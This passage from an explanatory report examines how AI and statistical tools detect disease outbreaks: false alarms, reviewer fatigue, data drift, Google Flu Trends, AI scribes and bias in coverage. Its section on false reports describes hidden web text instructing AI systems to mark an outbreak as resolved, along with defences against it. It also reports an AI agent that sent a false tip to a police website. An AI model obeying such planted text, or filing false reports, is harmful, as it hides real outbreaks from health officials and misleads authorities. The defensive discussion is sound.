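Delphi then built a full review system around the ranking, described in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025). The system can process up to 5 million data points a day. Reviewers see a ranked list with a chart for each series, and can compare a county with its neighbours, its state and the country. They record whether an unusual point is a data error, a possible health event or nothing of interest. During a three-month evaluation, the team added filters, summary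 maps and a display of how each score changed as data were revised.

Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast with the new system as with the old one, logging up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. But they had already given up on the old system's alerts and were looking through charts by hand, often guided by the news, even though the paper calls that system "alert-based". A bare ranked list, which Delphi had also tried, is a fairer comparison for the design. Reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system as with the list, or six times according to the paper's conclusion.

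Some of the gain came from less scrolling and easier note-taking, which is still useful. Only a few reviewers took part, and the events included data errors as well as possible outbreaks. Joshi and colleagues did not measure how many outbreaks the reviewers missed or whether any health department acted sooner. The evaluation is good evidence that ranking lets a small team review far more data, but it does not yet show that outbreaks are detected earlier.

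### Combining sources and grouping series

A department can also wait for two sources to agree. In the invented example, suppose each of the 2,000 series has a matching series from another source, such as pharmacy sales, with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, both series give a false alarm at the same time 0.0025% of the time, or 1.5 times a month across the department. Sensitivity falls to 64%, because both series have to detect the outbreak, but positive predictive value rises to about 30%.

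Real sources are not independent. Oleribe, Uzoaru and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence*, attribute some false outbreak alerts to seasonal trends, media coverage and changes in behaviour, any of which can affect several sources at once. A television report about food poisoning might send worried people to both the emergency department and the pharmacy. Sources also respond to an outbreak at different times. Deaths usually rise after cases, so a rule that requires both to rise on the same day would miss the start of an outbreak. England's analysts use agreement between sources as one part of an alarm's score, which is safer than requiring it.

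Grouping related series can reduce false alarms and reveal outbreaks that are too small to see in any one place. Suppose five neighbouring clinics each expect 4 cases, with a standard deviation of 2, and each sees 7. Each clinic is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, which is below an alarm threshold of three. Together they have 35 cases where 20 were expected, and if the clinics vary independently, the combined standard deviation is about 4.5. The group is therefore 3.4 standard deviations above normal and triggers an alarm. Scan statistics automate this by searching many combinations of places and dates for the most unusual one.

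Grouping can hide an outbreak too. If cases had risen at only one of the five clinics, from 4 to 12, the total would have been 28, less than two standard deviations above normal. Delphi tried combining its alerts by type of data and found that this masked important events, because nobody could tell in advance which grouping would be useful.

ESSENCE, the software that CDC and many states use for emergency-department data, also adjusts for the number of tests it runs. It can limit the expected share of false alarms in a summary list, according to Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*. They also suggest simpler restrictions, such as testing all ages together or, for a national monitor, showing only alarms with at least 5 to 10 cases. A minimum case count could remove a lot of noise, but it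 would be a bad rule for diseases such as botulism, where a single case needs an urgent response.

### Do people catch the errors?

People who see too many false alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. CDC's version of ESSENCE was producing about 35,000 alarms a week in 2019, and Coletta and Zhou report that staff often ignored them. Checking them all at one minute each would have taken 583 hours a week, or about 15 people working full time. Those alarms were spread across many departments, but some local systems alone produced as many as 5,000 a week.

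Delphi's reviewers gave up on their alerts partly because, on a quiet day, they couldn't tell whether there was no outbreak or someone had set the threshold badly. Months of correct negative results can have a similar effect, as Shanghai's staff may find after ruling out unexplained pneumonia in every case their system flagged. After dismissing 300 false alarms in a row, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

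Staff could also have the opposite problem and trust the software too much. This tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly is called automation bias. Lake and colleagues propose showing analysts a forecast for each alarm, such as "1% alert, 3% monitor, 96% no action", and suggest that this would be particularly useful for training new staff. But new staff are probably the least able to recognise when the forecast is wrong. Anyone who followed the recommended classifier's labels would have taken no action on eight of the 62 real alerts. Lake and colleagues insist that people should make the final decision, but they did not test whether analysts would overrule the software in those eight cases.

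The Carnegie Mellon evaluation gives mixed evidence about how carefully reviewers checked. They marked many highly ranked points as unimportant, so they weren't simply accepting the program's choices. But they made no corrections to their recorded events in three months, whereas the earlier trial of the bare ranked list had led to at least three corrections. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of accuracy, but it could also mean that reviewers were less likely to go back and question their decisions.

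Even a careful reviewer, who can dismiss false alarms, won't see an outbreak that triggered no alarm or sits far down a ranked list. Analysts in England could add events they had noticed themselves, and these made up about 0.1% of the records. That share is tiny, but so is the share of alarms that led to an alert. Staff who spend the whole day clearing a queue of alarms have no time to notice such events.

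People with local knowledge can also detect outbreaks better than an algorithm. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* (Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues, 2008) compared 3,582 automatic signals with 4,427 outbreak reports from German health departments, covering *Campylobacter* and norovirus. The local departments had higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. Newer algorithms would probably narrow the gap, but a local official may know that twelve patients attended the same wedding, which case counts don't show. Burkom and colleagues say that successful ESSENCE users don't base their response on alarms alone. These users value the software more for following up a doctor's suspicion, checking a rumour or tracking a known outbreak.

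Human review is therefore a weak safeguard when one person has hundreds of alarms to clear, and a much stronger one when that person has twenty and enough time to investigate them. A department could test its reviewers with the same kind of disguised records of past outbreaks that could test Shanghai's software. It could give some of the records a low score and count how many the reviewers catch on busy and quiet days. If reviewers also recorded their own judgement before seeing the score, the department could learn how often the software changes their minds and whether those changes are improvements.

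## What happens when the data are late, incomplete or changing?

Late, incomplete or changing data can trigger a false alarm or hide an outbreak. Hiding an outbreak is worse, because staff get no alarm to investigate. Departments can catch many faults with simple checks, such as counting the files that arrive each day. Data drift is a change in how data arise that makes a model built on older data less accurate. It is harder to notice, because every file can still arrive on time and look normal. Drift probably contributed to the failure of Google Flu Trends, an early attempt to track influenza through web searches. AI now causes some drift itself, as software writes more of the notes and codes that surveillance programs use.

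### When fifty hospitals become sixty

Suppose fifty hospitals send a health department records of their emergency visits. Each has about 100 visits a day, 10 of them for fever, so the department counts 500 fever visits a day. Then ten similar hospitals join the feed, and the count rises to 600 with no change in illness. If the count normally has a standard deviation of 25, the new figure is four standard deviations above the average, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

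How long the alarms continue depends on the detector. EARS uses a seven-day baseline, so within about ten days the baseline and the current counts both cover sixty hospitals, and the alarms stop. The Farrington method uses several years of history and could keep raising alarms for months.

The same fault can hide an outbreak. If ten of the sixty hospitals stop sending data in a week when fever visits rise by a fifth, the two changes cancel out and the count stays at 600.

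When the number of reporting hospitals changes, dividing fever visits by all visits solves much of the problem. If 10% of visits are for fever, the share stays at 10% whether fifty or sixty hospitals report. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) used such shares for ten flu seasons in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Over that time, New York City's feed went from covering 88% of the city's emergency visits to more than 95%, which alone would have raised a raw count by about 8%.

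Shares can mislead too. If the ten new hospitals treat only children, and a quarter of their visits are for fever, the overall share rises from 10% to 12.5%. It also rises when people with minor injuries stay home during a snowstorm. A safer check is to recalculate the trend using only hospitals that reported throughout the period.

Other common faults can also mislead in both directions.

| Fault | How it can look like an outbreak | How it can hide one | Check |
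|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | Software fills in missing onset dates with the report date, so cases from several weeks seem to start on one day | Cases with no address drop out of the local count | Track blank, unknown and default entries for each hospital |
| Duplicates | A hospital resends a file, and every case in it counts twice | A program that removes duplicates merges twins with the same surname, birth date and address | Match record numbers as well as names, and review a sample of merged records |
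| Delayed batches | Three days of records arrive on Monday and look like a surge | The most recent days look quiet | Count by date of visit, and compare files received with files expected |
| Changed codes or case definitions | A broader definition brings in patients who did not count before | A program searches for a code that hospitals no longer use | Run the old and new rules on the same records for several months |

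*Assessment of a Syndromic Surveillance System Based on Morbidity Data* applied the batch check to a French network of emergency departments. It compared the number of daily files that arrived with the number expected, which was the number of participating departments multiplied by the 92 days of surveillance. Fifty hospitals, for example, would be expected to send 4,600 files. A health department should also run the check for each hospital, because if one of those fifty sent nothing for a month, the total would fall by less than 1%.

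Changing a case definition can shift the count much more than most outbreaks do. If Romania had stopped accepting doctors' diagnoses of pertussis, the count in its southeast would have fallen by 73% without any change in the disease. Counting cases under both definitions for a while shows how to compare the new figures with the old ones.

Late data also change after publication. CDC's network for influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat) collects weekly figures from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers, and CDC publishes a first figure six days after each week ends. Kandula and Shaman (2019) report in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that this figure takes at least two to three weeks to settle and sometimes changes months later. A department should save every version of the data, because a model tested only on corrected numbers will look better than it is, as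 Google's COVID-19 software did.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. To build it, Google compared the 50 million most common US searches with CDC's flu data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. A regression then converted the frequency of those searches into the estimate. The service started in November 2008 and published its estimates about a day after each week ended, while CDC's took one to two weeks.

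Google built its flu model by choosing from 50 million searches to match only 1,152 data points, so many searches would fit by luck or because they also peaked in winter. Engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Any seasonal searches they missed would have made the model partly track winter instead of flu.

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus began to spread outside the usual season, and the model almost completely missed it. Four seasons later, it overestimated how much flu there was.

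| Peak share of visits for influenza-like illness | Health agencies' data | Google's live estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, winter 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The comparison for New York is rougher than the national one because the city's data come from emergency departments, while Google scaled its estimates to match CDC's network. Google's 2009 estimate also covered the whole state, not just the city.

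Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 using data from the first part of the pandemic. In an evaluation by a team from Google and CDC, the new version reproduced 94% of the extra illness in the spring wave, compared with 3% for the original (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). Because the new version was trained on data from that wave, this result is not evidence that it would detect the next one.

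In 2012–13, the model put the start of flu season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late, and at times its estimate was more than double CDC's. Its estimates were also too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause of the overestimates than the popular explanation, that alarming news about a severe flu season made healthy people search for flu. The news may have contributed, but it can't explain two years of overestimates, and the rebuilt model had handled earlier flu scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cold could then click through to a search about flu, which the model would count. This explanation fits the evidence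 that searches about treating flu, and about telling it from a cold, closely followed the model's errors. Outsiders could not test it directly because Google never published the 45 searches.

Ordinary accuracy checks could easily have missed the problem. In 2012–13, Google's weekly estimates and CDC's figures had a high R² of 0.90, even though Google overestimated the season's extra illness by a factor of 2.7. R² here measures how closely two lines rise and fall together, so it would be a perfect 1 even if one were always exactly double the other. A department should therefore also check how large its errors are and whether they mostly go in the same direction.

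Google's errors were mostly in the same direction, which made them correctable. A model that used only older CDC data and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

Kandula and Shaman later corrected each new Google estimate with a machine-learning model that used the previous three weeks of Google and CDC figures. This cut the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. Squaring exaggerates large errors, so the typical error fell by less, roughly a quarter in ordinary seasons and a little over half in 2012–13. The test was fair because the model used the incomplete CDC figures available each week. The corrected estimates were more accurate than those first CDC figures, and adding the corrected estimates to forecasts improved them up to four weeks ahead in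 most regions.

Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason. The search data were still useful, but only when combined with clinic data and constantly recalibrated. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* found that searches in England still matched the timing and shape of symptom waves in winter 2023–24.

### People now ask chatbots

Search has changed since that winter. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that AI answered 1% of COVID-19 searches in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. Many people also skip the search engine. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*, describing a June 2026 Pew survey, reports that about one in four use chatbots to work out what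 is causing their symptoms. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all the people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. The habit will therefore probably last.

Changes in how people search could mislead a model that estimates flu from searches. In an invented example, 900 people in a city have flu in 2023, and each makes three searches about it, for a total of 2,700. Three winters later, 900 people again have flu, but 300 ask a chatbot instead of searching. The other 600 get an AI answer at the top of the results page and make only two searches each. The total is now 1,200, so flu seems to have fallen by 56%.

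Even before chatbots, searches and doctor visits were diverging. US searches for "cough" roughly tripled between 2004 and 2019, while visits for cough fell by 41.5% per capita. A model can correct for a slow change like this if someone regularly compares its estimates with clinic data. A sudden change is more dangerous, such as when a search company starts using AI to answer questions about one disease during an outbreak. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* warns that AI may change what search interest reflects, but it does not measure the effect on disease estimates.

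Chatbot conversations could in principle replace some of the lost information. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask its chatbot about health, according to KFF's *AI Health Tools Raise Safety Concerns*. A conversation may include the day someone fell ill, their temperature and a test result, details that a search rarely includes. But the companies hold these records, and a count of conversations about fever would have the same weakness as Google Flu Trends. If a new version of a chatbot started asking everyone with a cough about fever, the count would jump overnight. A department could rely on these counts only if the company told it about every such change and staff kept checking the counts against clinic data.

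### What AI scribes do to clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical visits and draft the doctors' notes, and other AI tools suggest the diagnosis codes. The share of US clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to American Medical Association surveys cited by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For a surveillance program that learned from notes doctors typed themselves, this change is a form of data drift.

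*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20,000 annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes from AI scribes averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for notes that doctors wrote without a scribe in the same period. The AI scribes' notes also recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but only 9% of visits with an AI scribe had a diagnosis code for depression, compared with 12% of those without a scribe. Patients' average scores on a depression questionnaire were the same in both groups.

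A system that read the notes would therefore have found more mental illness among the patients with AI scribes, while one that counted codes would have found about a quarter less. The scribe may not have caused the whole difference. Of the patients with scribes, 17% had a depression code in the previous two years, compared with 20% of the others, and doctors who adopt scribes early may differ from those who don't. After adjusting for earlier diagnoses, the researchers still found lower odds of a depression diagnosis, prescription or referral. Scribes could affect counts of fever or vomiting in the same way, but the study was about depression and doesn't show how large that effect would be.

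Whether notes get longer or shorter with an AI scribe also varies between hospitals. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, while a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that they were longer. A health department therefore can't apply the same correction to every hospital.

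Diagnosis codes can change even more than the notes. Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions* reports on an insurers' study of anaemia after heavy bleeding in maternity patients. In the 10% of hospitals where case complexity had risen fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from roughly 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% in early 2025. Blood transfusions rose only slightly, according to Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*.

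The insurers blame AI coding tools, but they inferred this from the pattern and have a financial interest in lower bills. Picking the hospitals with the fastest growth in complexity also makes the rise look steeper than it was elsewhere. HFMA (2026), an association for hospital finance staff, reports the opposing view that hospitals are documenting more accurately. It makes little difference to surveillance who is right, because a detector would flag an outbreak if AI tripled the recorded rate of a condition, even by correcting years of undercounting.

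AI scribes can also get the facts wrong. In a presentation for the National Academies, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The doctor and patient agreed to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

Mistakes like this can spread when another AI reads the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital patients. They had one language model add an unsupported diagnosis to a note as a possibility, then asked a second model to summarise the patient's stay. The false diagnosis appeared in about 25% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was not. Five other models repeated it between 2.5% and 31% of the time. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not noticeably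 change.

The models almost always still described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. A surveillance program that separates suspected from confirmed cases would limit the damage, but a search for early warnings usually includes suspected cases. A doctor who reviewed a sample judged that only 14 of 24 added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Because the errors were artificial, the experiment shows how often a false diagnosis spreads but not how often real scribes create one.

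Rewording can also remove information. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that programs that assign diagnosis codes scored 4% to 10% lower on clinical notes rephrased by language models than on the originals. Rephrasing the notes in short pieces closed much of that gap. Programs doing three simpler prediction tasks, such as predicting deaths in hospital, did about as well as before. Coding depends on small details, and details such as recent travel matter for disease surveillance too.

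A department can look for these changes by comparing the mix of codes over time, as *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) suggests. It uses the population stability index, which adds up one term for each code:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose fever codes rise from 20% of visits to 30%, and all other codes fall from 80% to 70%. The two terms are 0.041 and 0.013, so the index is about 0.05. Calculating the index for each hospital every week would quickly show where the mix of codes has shifted, but not why, because a real flu epidemic changes the mix too.

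To find the cause, staff can compare the codes with data the scribe doesn't write. If flu diagnoses double at one hospital but positive flu tests and prescriptions for flu drugs stay flat, the software is a more likely cause than the virus. It would also help if hospitals told the department when they install or update a scribe or coding tool. Staff could mark that date on the chart and compare the hospital with others that made no change.

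### False reports and planted text

News scanners and public complaint forms can be manipulated because anyone can write the text they collect. Companies and political campaigns have used tricks to make a product or candidate trend on Twitter, and a language model makes it easy to produce fifty versions of a story about a poisoned water supply. A scanner that groups identical articles would catch exact copies, but it could count rewritten versions with slightly different death counts as independent confirmation.

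Software can also send false reports without anyone intending to deceive. Fortune reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Many health departments have similar online forms for food poisoning complaints. If a department counts those complaints automatically, a few dozen from a malfunctioning agent could look like an outbreak at one restaurant.

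Planted text can mislead a language model because the model receives its instructions and the article as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the article as an instruction. For example, a web page about sick poultry workers could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to classify the event as resolved. A person would not see the instruction, but the model could follow it and hide the event. Planted text could also make a harmless event look urgent.

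The main protection is to limit what one report can do. The model that reads outside text should only be able to fill in fixed fields, such as place, disease and number of cases. It should not be able to close an event or send an alert. Staff should count original sources instead of articles, and ask who saw the patients. Before inspecting a restaurant because of complaint forms, they can call a few of the people who submitted them. A strict filter against machine-made reports could reject a real complaint that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. Departments can also plant harmless instructions in test articles and count how often the model follows them.

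### Errors that language models add

A language model can also introduce errors when it extracts data from accurate reports. In the European Commission's test on WHO's outbreak notices, about one in five case counts the models extracted was wrong, and the models missed many other counts. The errors included invented numbers and numbers taken from the wrong part of a report.

Different errors distort a chart in different ways. Suppose an article says that a district has 12 new cases, bringing its total to 240. If a model records 240 new cases, the chart shows 20 times as many new cases as were reported. If it assigns the cases to the capital, where the health minister spoke, the chart shows an outbreak there and misses the one in the district. If it records the article's date as the date of illness, an outbreak from last month appears to have begun today.

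Missed counts can also distort the trend. Large outbreaks tend to produce long reports with several kinds of count, which are probably the hardest for a system to read. The system could then undercount an outbreak more as it grows.

Conflicting figures are another risk. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how language models evaluate sources, includes a scenario in which colleagues give three estimates of how common a disease is. A health officer, who is about to advise on closing schools, estimates 2.5% from clinical impressions. State hospital data indicate 8.5%, and an epidemiologist's model gives 2.0%. A summary with only one figure would hide a fourfold disagreement, so a language model should report each number with its source and method.

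Simple rules catch many of these errors. Confirmed cases can't exceed total cases, a running total should rarely fall, and the town has to be in the country the report names. The software can also require the exact sentence behind each number and check that the sentence appears in the source. This stops most invented counts, but a real sentence can still be about the wrong week or district, so a person should check any number that would trigger a response.

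Staff also need to measure the errors that get past the rules. They could check 100 randomly chosen reports a month by hand, including some in which the model found nothing. If five contain errors, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline in accuracy, but not a small one.

Improving the model can also cause a false alarm. If an update raises the share of case counts the model finds from 60% to 80%, recorded cases rise by a third overnight, much as they did when ten hospitals joined the feed. Before switching, a department should run the new version on several months of old reports and recalculate its baseline.

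## Whose illness do these systems miss?

Surveillance systems are most likely to miss people who rarely see a doctor, because the software has no record of them. Other people appear in the data, but with a missing diagnosis or blank fields. Some AI models also work less well on text in certain languages or about certain groups. A better model may fix some of these errors, such as misreading a note in Swahili, but it still can't count patients who never came to a clinic.

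### Two districts with the same outbreak

In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 infections. In North, 60% of infected people seek care. In South only 25% do, perhaps because the nearest clinic is far away. If doctors diagnose and report everyone who comes, the health department sees 600 cases in North and 250 in South. An alarm set at 300 cases goes off for North but not for South.

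The department can correct the counts with a simple formula:

estimated infections = recorded cases ÷ ascertainment

This gives 600 ÷ 0.60 = 1,000 for North and 250 ÷ 0.25 = 1,000 for South.

In practice, nobody knows ascertainment this precisely. If South's could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, the estimate runs from about 1,670 infections down to 710. That range is wide but good enough for this decision, because even the lowest estimate is well above the 500 infections that correspond to North's alarm threshold of 300 cases.

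A survey would narrow the range. If the department asked 400 randomly chosen people who had recently been ill, and 100 of them had sought care, ascertainment would probably be between 21% and 29%, which would put the estimate between about 860 and 1,200. If one in twenty residents had been ill, the department might have to contact 8,000 to find those 400. The survey would miss infections without symptoms, so the department would also need to test some people who feel well.

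Wastewater can help compare districts. If sewage from North and South contains about the same amount of virus per resident, but North records 2.4 times as many cases, the difference is probably in who seeks care. Wastewater won't show the actual number of infections in either district.

Many detectors compare each district with its own past, which is fairer than a fixed threshold but still favours North. Suppose each district normally has 100 infections a week, and the number rises to 140. North records 60% of its infections, so its count rises from 60 to 84. South records 25%, so its count rises from 25 to 35. If the counts vary only by chance, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, or 7.7 for North and 5 for South. North is then 3.1 standard deviations above normal and South only 2.0, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only in North. Dividing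 each count by the share of infections recorded doesn't help, because it enlarges the random variation as much as the rise. To detect the rise in South, the health department would need to record more of South's infections or lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

### When resources follow recorded cases

These gaps can persist because departments often send help where the data show the most disease. Suppose the department sends all ten of its mobile testing teams to North, where each finds 30 infections a month that clinics would have missed. The next month, each district again has 1,000 infections, but the data now show 900 in North and 250 in South. The 300 extra cases will make it look as if the teams went to the right place. A model that learns from these data will estimate that North has 3.6 times as much disease as South, up from 2.4, and recommend sending the teams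 to North again.

Dividing the teams in proportion to recorded cases is less harmful. With seven teams in North and three in South, the counts would be 810 and 340. North would still appear to have 2.4 times as much disease as South, so the error would stop growing, but nothing in the data would correct it.

Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, measured one part of this loop, the step from skewed data to skewed resources. They examined location data that the company SafeGraph collected from about 47 million US mobile phones. CDC and several cities used the data in their response to COVID-19. To find out whom the phones missed, the researchers needed an independent count of people at particular places. They used official records from North Carolina's 2018 election, which gave the age and race of 539,607 voters at 558 polling places, and compared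 them with the extra phones SafeGraph detected there on election day.

The phone data captured a smaller share of voters at places where more of them were over 65 or non-white. If officials had handed out masks in proportion to phone traffic, the places with the oldest and least white voters would have received 37% too few, and those with the youngest and whitest voters 33% too many. The researchers calculated this allocation rather than observing a real one, so the study can't show whether skewed resources skewed later data. It also compares places rather than individuals.

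SafeGraph's own check had found its data well balanced, but it looked at the country as a whole and at one characteristic at a time. Younger people in North Carolina were more often non-white, so good coverage of the young could partly hide poor coverage of non-white voters. The phone records that helped predict Ebola's spread in Congo may have similar gaps, since they leave out anyone who travels without a phone.

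Facilities can fall behind in the same way as districts. Zahid and colleagues note that agencies have already reported that AI systems detect too little in facilities with poorer data, and warn that places with few resources could systematically get later or less accurate surveillance.

### Places that make little news

News scanners detect outbreaks much better in some countries than in others. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared the number of flu articles in HealthMap and EIOS with laboratory-confirmed cases from 2013 to 2019, to test whether articles increased when flu outbreaks began in 24 countries. The systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks at some point, but only 22 within two weeks of the start. HealthMap detected no outbreaks that early in 12 of the countries, and EIOS detected none that early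 in 19.

HealthMap detected more outbreaks in countries with a higher human development index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy. It also collected few articles from 12 countries whose official languages it did not search, but language did not explain the differences in detection when the researchers compared countries statistically. In Bulgaria, one of the 12, HealthMap promptly detected two of seven outbreaks, which tied with the United Kingdom and the United States for its best record. The study had too few countries and early detections to rule out an effect of language, but it suggests that translation alone won't make coverage equal.

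The test probably understates what these systems can do with a disease like Ebola, because seasonal flu is rarely newsworthy and the researchers only counted articles, whereas an officer would read them. The official counts also have gaps, and they were sparse in Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam. It is therefore hardest to find out what the news scanner missed in places where ordinary surveillance is weakest.

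A list of detected events partly reflects who reports illness and who is looking for it. When South Korea's disease agency used EIOS in 2023, 44% of the events it found were in Asia and 19% were in North America, according to Kim and colleagues. Those shares don't show that Asia had more than twice as many outbreaks as North America.

### Patients with wrong or incomplete records

The more often people visit a doctor, the more chances they have to be diagnosed. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* (Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues, 2024) studied the records of 454,612 patients aged 18 to 44 at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. In those records, patients with asthma had 3.01 times the odds of having diabetes as patients without asthma, compared with 1.23 times in a national telephone survey.

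Much of the difference probably comes from how often people saw a doctor. Patients with recorded diabetes averaged 45 visits, and the others averaged 14. Someone who comes in often for asthma is more likely to be tested for diabetes, while someone with undiagnosed diabetes who comes in once counts as healthy. Diabetes itself causes some of the extra visits, so the gap in visits isn't all bias.

The researchers tried several corrections. One used only the 40% of patients whose records contained enough information to judge whether they had diabetes, and gave extra weight to those who resembled the patients left out. This reduced the ratio to 1.79. Another kept all the patients but adjusted for their number of visits, which reduced it to 1.42. That is close to the 1.38 from a second national survey, which includes blood tests. Patients at one New York hospital group differ from the country as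 a whole, so an exact match would be surprising.

The uncorrected records were closer to the surveys on race and ethnicity, but still biased. In the records, the odds of diabetes for Latino patients were 1.93 times those for White patients, compared with 1.53 in the telephone survey. Conderino and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors screened Latino and Black people for diabetes more often than White people, and Asian people less often. A group that doctors test less will look healthier than it is, and a model trained on the records will reproduce that error.

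This matters beyond diabetes because health departments increasingly use such records to track infectious and chronic diseases, as Dixon and Holmes (2026) note in *Public Health and Epidemiology Informatics*. A hospital that tests every patient with a cough will record more flu than one that tests only the sickest, even if the same share of patients at each hospital have it.

The choice of case definition can also change estimates more for some groups than for others. *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* applied two definitions to the same Indiana records for 2022. The share of young adults counted as having type 2 diabetes was 4.1% under one definition and 2.4% under the other. The difference exceeded two percentage points for Hispanic people, for men and for people aged 35 to 44.

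Departments can't see such differences if race and ethnicity are left blank in case reports. In CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Surveillance 2023*, 28.8% of chlamydia cases had missing, unknown or "other" race and no record of Hispanic ethnicity. The figure was 19.7% for gonorrhoea and 5.6% for primary and secondary (early-stage) syphilis. *Multiple imputation of race and Hispanic ethnicity in national surveillance data* (Pondo, Torrone and Pagaoa, 2024) explains that local staff can't fully investigate every case, so a report may contain only what was on the laboratory result. The United States recorded more than 1.6 million chlamydia cases in 2023, compared with 53,007 cases of primary and secondary syphilis.

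The gaps were larger early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Race was missing from about half of case reports and more than three-quarters of laboratory reports, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Address Health Disparities, Race and Ethnicity Data Is Key* (2023). *COVID-19 Case Surveillance* found complete race and ethnicity data in 56.9% of the individual records CDC received for April to September 2020. CDC had individual records for only 73% of the cases that states had counted, so it had complete race and ethnicity data for about 41% of the counted cases.

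### Filling in the blanks

Software can estimate the missing fields. Pondo and colleagues used multiple imputation on 2.5 million reported cases from 2019, when race and ethnicity were missing for 33% of chlamydia cases. For each incomplete record, the program finds three complete ones that closely match it on age, sex, disease and area, then copies the race and ethnicity from one of them at random. It repeats this for the whole dataset 15 times, and the spread between the 15 versions shows how uncertain the result is.

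The method gave reasonable estimates for large groups, but for small groups the ranges were often too wide to use. In a test using Kansas data, the estimated chlamydia rate among multiracial women aged 20 to 24 was between 1.3 and 16,986.5 per 100,000. A program that printed only its best guess would look more useful but be more misleading, because it would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

Imputation also assumes that people with blank fields resemble people of the same age, sex and area whose fields are complete. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* describes a registry of children with arthritis in which 29% of patients had no recorded race and 31% no recorded ethnicity. When staff at six centres filled in the gaps, the patients whose data had been missing were more often Hispanic or of "other" race than those with complete data from the start. A department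 could test its own imputation by filling in a random sample of a few hundred blank records in the same way and comparing the answers with the imputed values.

### Do language models work equally well for everyone?

Language models learn mostly from English text, and most do worse in languages with little text online. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. The table shows the results for the multiple-choice questions and the tests of whether one medical statement follows from another.

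| Language | Average accuracy compared with English, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 lower |
| Thai | 5.9 lower |
| Japanese | 6.1 lower |
| Chinese | 6.5 lower |
| Swahili | 15.4 lower |
| Zulu | 28.9 lower |

The averages combine models with very different results. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. The gap reached 26.8 points among downloadable models, which is a problem for departments whose records have to stay on site. Several of the downloadable models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

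A department also can't judge this from a model's overall score. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, two of the downloadable models, both answered about 65% of the questions correctly, but Gemma's gap was 9.7 points and Qwen's was 26.8. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared 56 models and found that nearly all of them had pronounced gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

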